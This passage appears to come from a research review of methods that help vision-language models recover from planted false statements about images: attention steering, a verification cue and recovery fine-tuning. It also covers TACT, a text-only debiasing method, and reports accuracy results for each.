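*Seeing Is Not Checking* compares three remedies on the same task, in which the model's reasoning begins with a false statement about the image. The first remedy changes the model's attention while it writes. Doubling attention to the image, or amplifying it step by step with the SAVAA method, changed recovery by −2.7 to +4.7 percentage points in two models. When the false statement was presented as a condition of the problem, a stronger version of SAVAA that also reduces attention to text increased the number of MiMo-VL-7B responses that reached the length limit from 73 to 356 out of 750.

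The second remedy adds "Let me check this condition against the image" after the planted statement. This raised recovery on photographs but sometimes lowered it on other images. The largest gains were on charts, where recovery rose by 29.5 points for ERNIE-4.5-VL and 25.4 points for InternVL3.5-8B, but GLM-4.1V-9B's recovery on mathematics fell by 13.5 points.

The cue also made models lose correct answers when the planted statement was true. Kimi-VL-A3B kept only 77.6% of its correct answers on charts, a slightly smaller share than Qwen3.6-35B did. In one case, Qwen3.6-35B followed the instruction to check the statement, confirmed it against the chart and answered "True", although the question asked for the difference between two values.

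The third remedy is to fine-tune models on examples of recovering from a false statement. Each example starts with the false statement, checks it against the image and reaches the right answer. The researchers also trained a control version of each model on the same questions with true statements. In both cases, they excluded the planted statement from the training loss so that the models didn't learn to write it. They then tested both versions on different questions, all of which the original model could answer both unaided and after a true statement.

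| Correct answers | InternVL3.5-8B: original / control / recovery training | MiMo-VL-7B: original / control / recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| After a false statement | 61.1% / 69.6% / 88.4% | 70.3% / 58.8% / 85.2% |
| After "Looking at the image" and a false statement | 43.8% / 63.9% / 87.3% | 54.8% / 57.2% / 82.8% |
| After a true statement | 100% / 88.2% / 96.2% | 100% / 75.5% / 93.5% |

The second row is the best evidence that the models learned more than how to respond to one particular wording. The phrase "Looking at the image" had made the original models more likely to adopt a false statement. None of the demonstrations contained that phrase, yet recovery training nearly eliminated the extra damage it caused.

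The models also lost few correct answers through recovery training. The original models score 100% after a true statement only because the researchers selected questions those models had already answered correctly, so some decline is likely on any new attempt. After recovery training, the models kept about as many correct answers as the original models do after a neutral sentence.

The comparison with the control versions is less clear because they often ran out of space before answering. This happened in 135 of 750 responses to false statements for InternVL's control version and 230 for MiMo's, compared with 42 and 96 after recovery training. Across all 750 questions, including those that the original models couldn't answer, recovery training beat the control by 19.5 points for InternVL and 25.4 for MiMo. Counting only finished responses reduces the advantage to 11.1 and 13.7 points, so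 part of it comes from finishing more often.

The researchers inserted all these errors. Their closest test of the models' own errors used 250 photograph questions with nothing inserted. InternVL answered 68.0% correctly before training, 71.2% after the control training and 77.6% after recovery training. Among finished responses, however, the control version scored slightly higher, at 85.6% against 83.3%. MiMo answered 83.2% correctly after the control training and 82.4% after recovery training. Learning to reject planted statements therefore did not clearly help these models with ordinary questions. The test images were of the same three types as the training images, so the models applied their training to new wording but were not tested on new kinds of image.

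### Changing expectations with text alone

*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* describes TACT, a training method that uses no images. The method is based on the researchers' argument that models often detect an unusual detail in an image, but their expectations override it. If so, training on unusual text descriptions might also help models with unusual images.

They start from ordinary facts, such as strawberries being red, and ask the model about each one several times in different words. If the model gives the usual answer at least 80% of the time, they treat the expectation as strong and replace the fact with an unlikely one, such as a strawberry with pink flesh. They then write a scene around the altered fact and turn that scene into questions.

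TACT keeps only questions that the model gets wrong and samples several more chains of thought for each. If any chain reaches the right answer by following the description, TACT pairs it with one that follows the usual expectation. If none does, a much larger model gets three attempts to produce a correct chain. TACT first trains the original model to imitate the correct chains, then applies DPO using the pairs from that model's own output. The image encoder stays frozen throughout.

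After Qwen3-VL-8B was trained to revise its answers, its average accuracy on three collections of images that defy common sense rose from 66.8% to 80.4%. The share of answers that followed the usual expectation fell from 31.5% to 18.2%. A version of Qwen3-VL with four times as many parameters scored 71.3% without this training.

Every training question has an unusual answer, so the model might have learned to choose the unusual one every time. The researchers tested for this with ordinary images from two of the same collections. Accuracy went from 94.2% to 94.0% on one and from 91.6% to 91.9% on the other, so the model had not just reversed its preference. It could still have lost some right answers and gained about as many others, because overall accuracy doesn't show changes on individual questions.

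TACT was tested on questions the model answers by itself, with no inserted errors, and the gain carried over from text to images. It makes the model less likely to start from the wrong hypothesis instead of teaching it to revise, which may be preferable when it works. It is uncertain how widely the gain applies, because accuracy on HallusionBench, which also tests whether expectations and illusions mislead a model, went from 74.8% to 74.6%. The tests also included no medical images. A model could learn from text that a patient may have one fused kidney and still be unable to recognise it on a scan, since TACT doesn't improve the image encoder.
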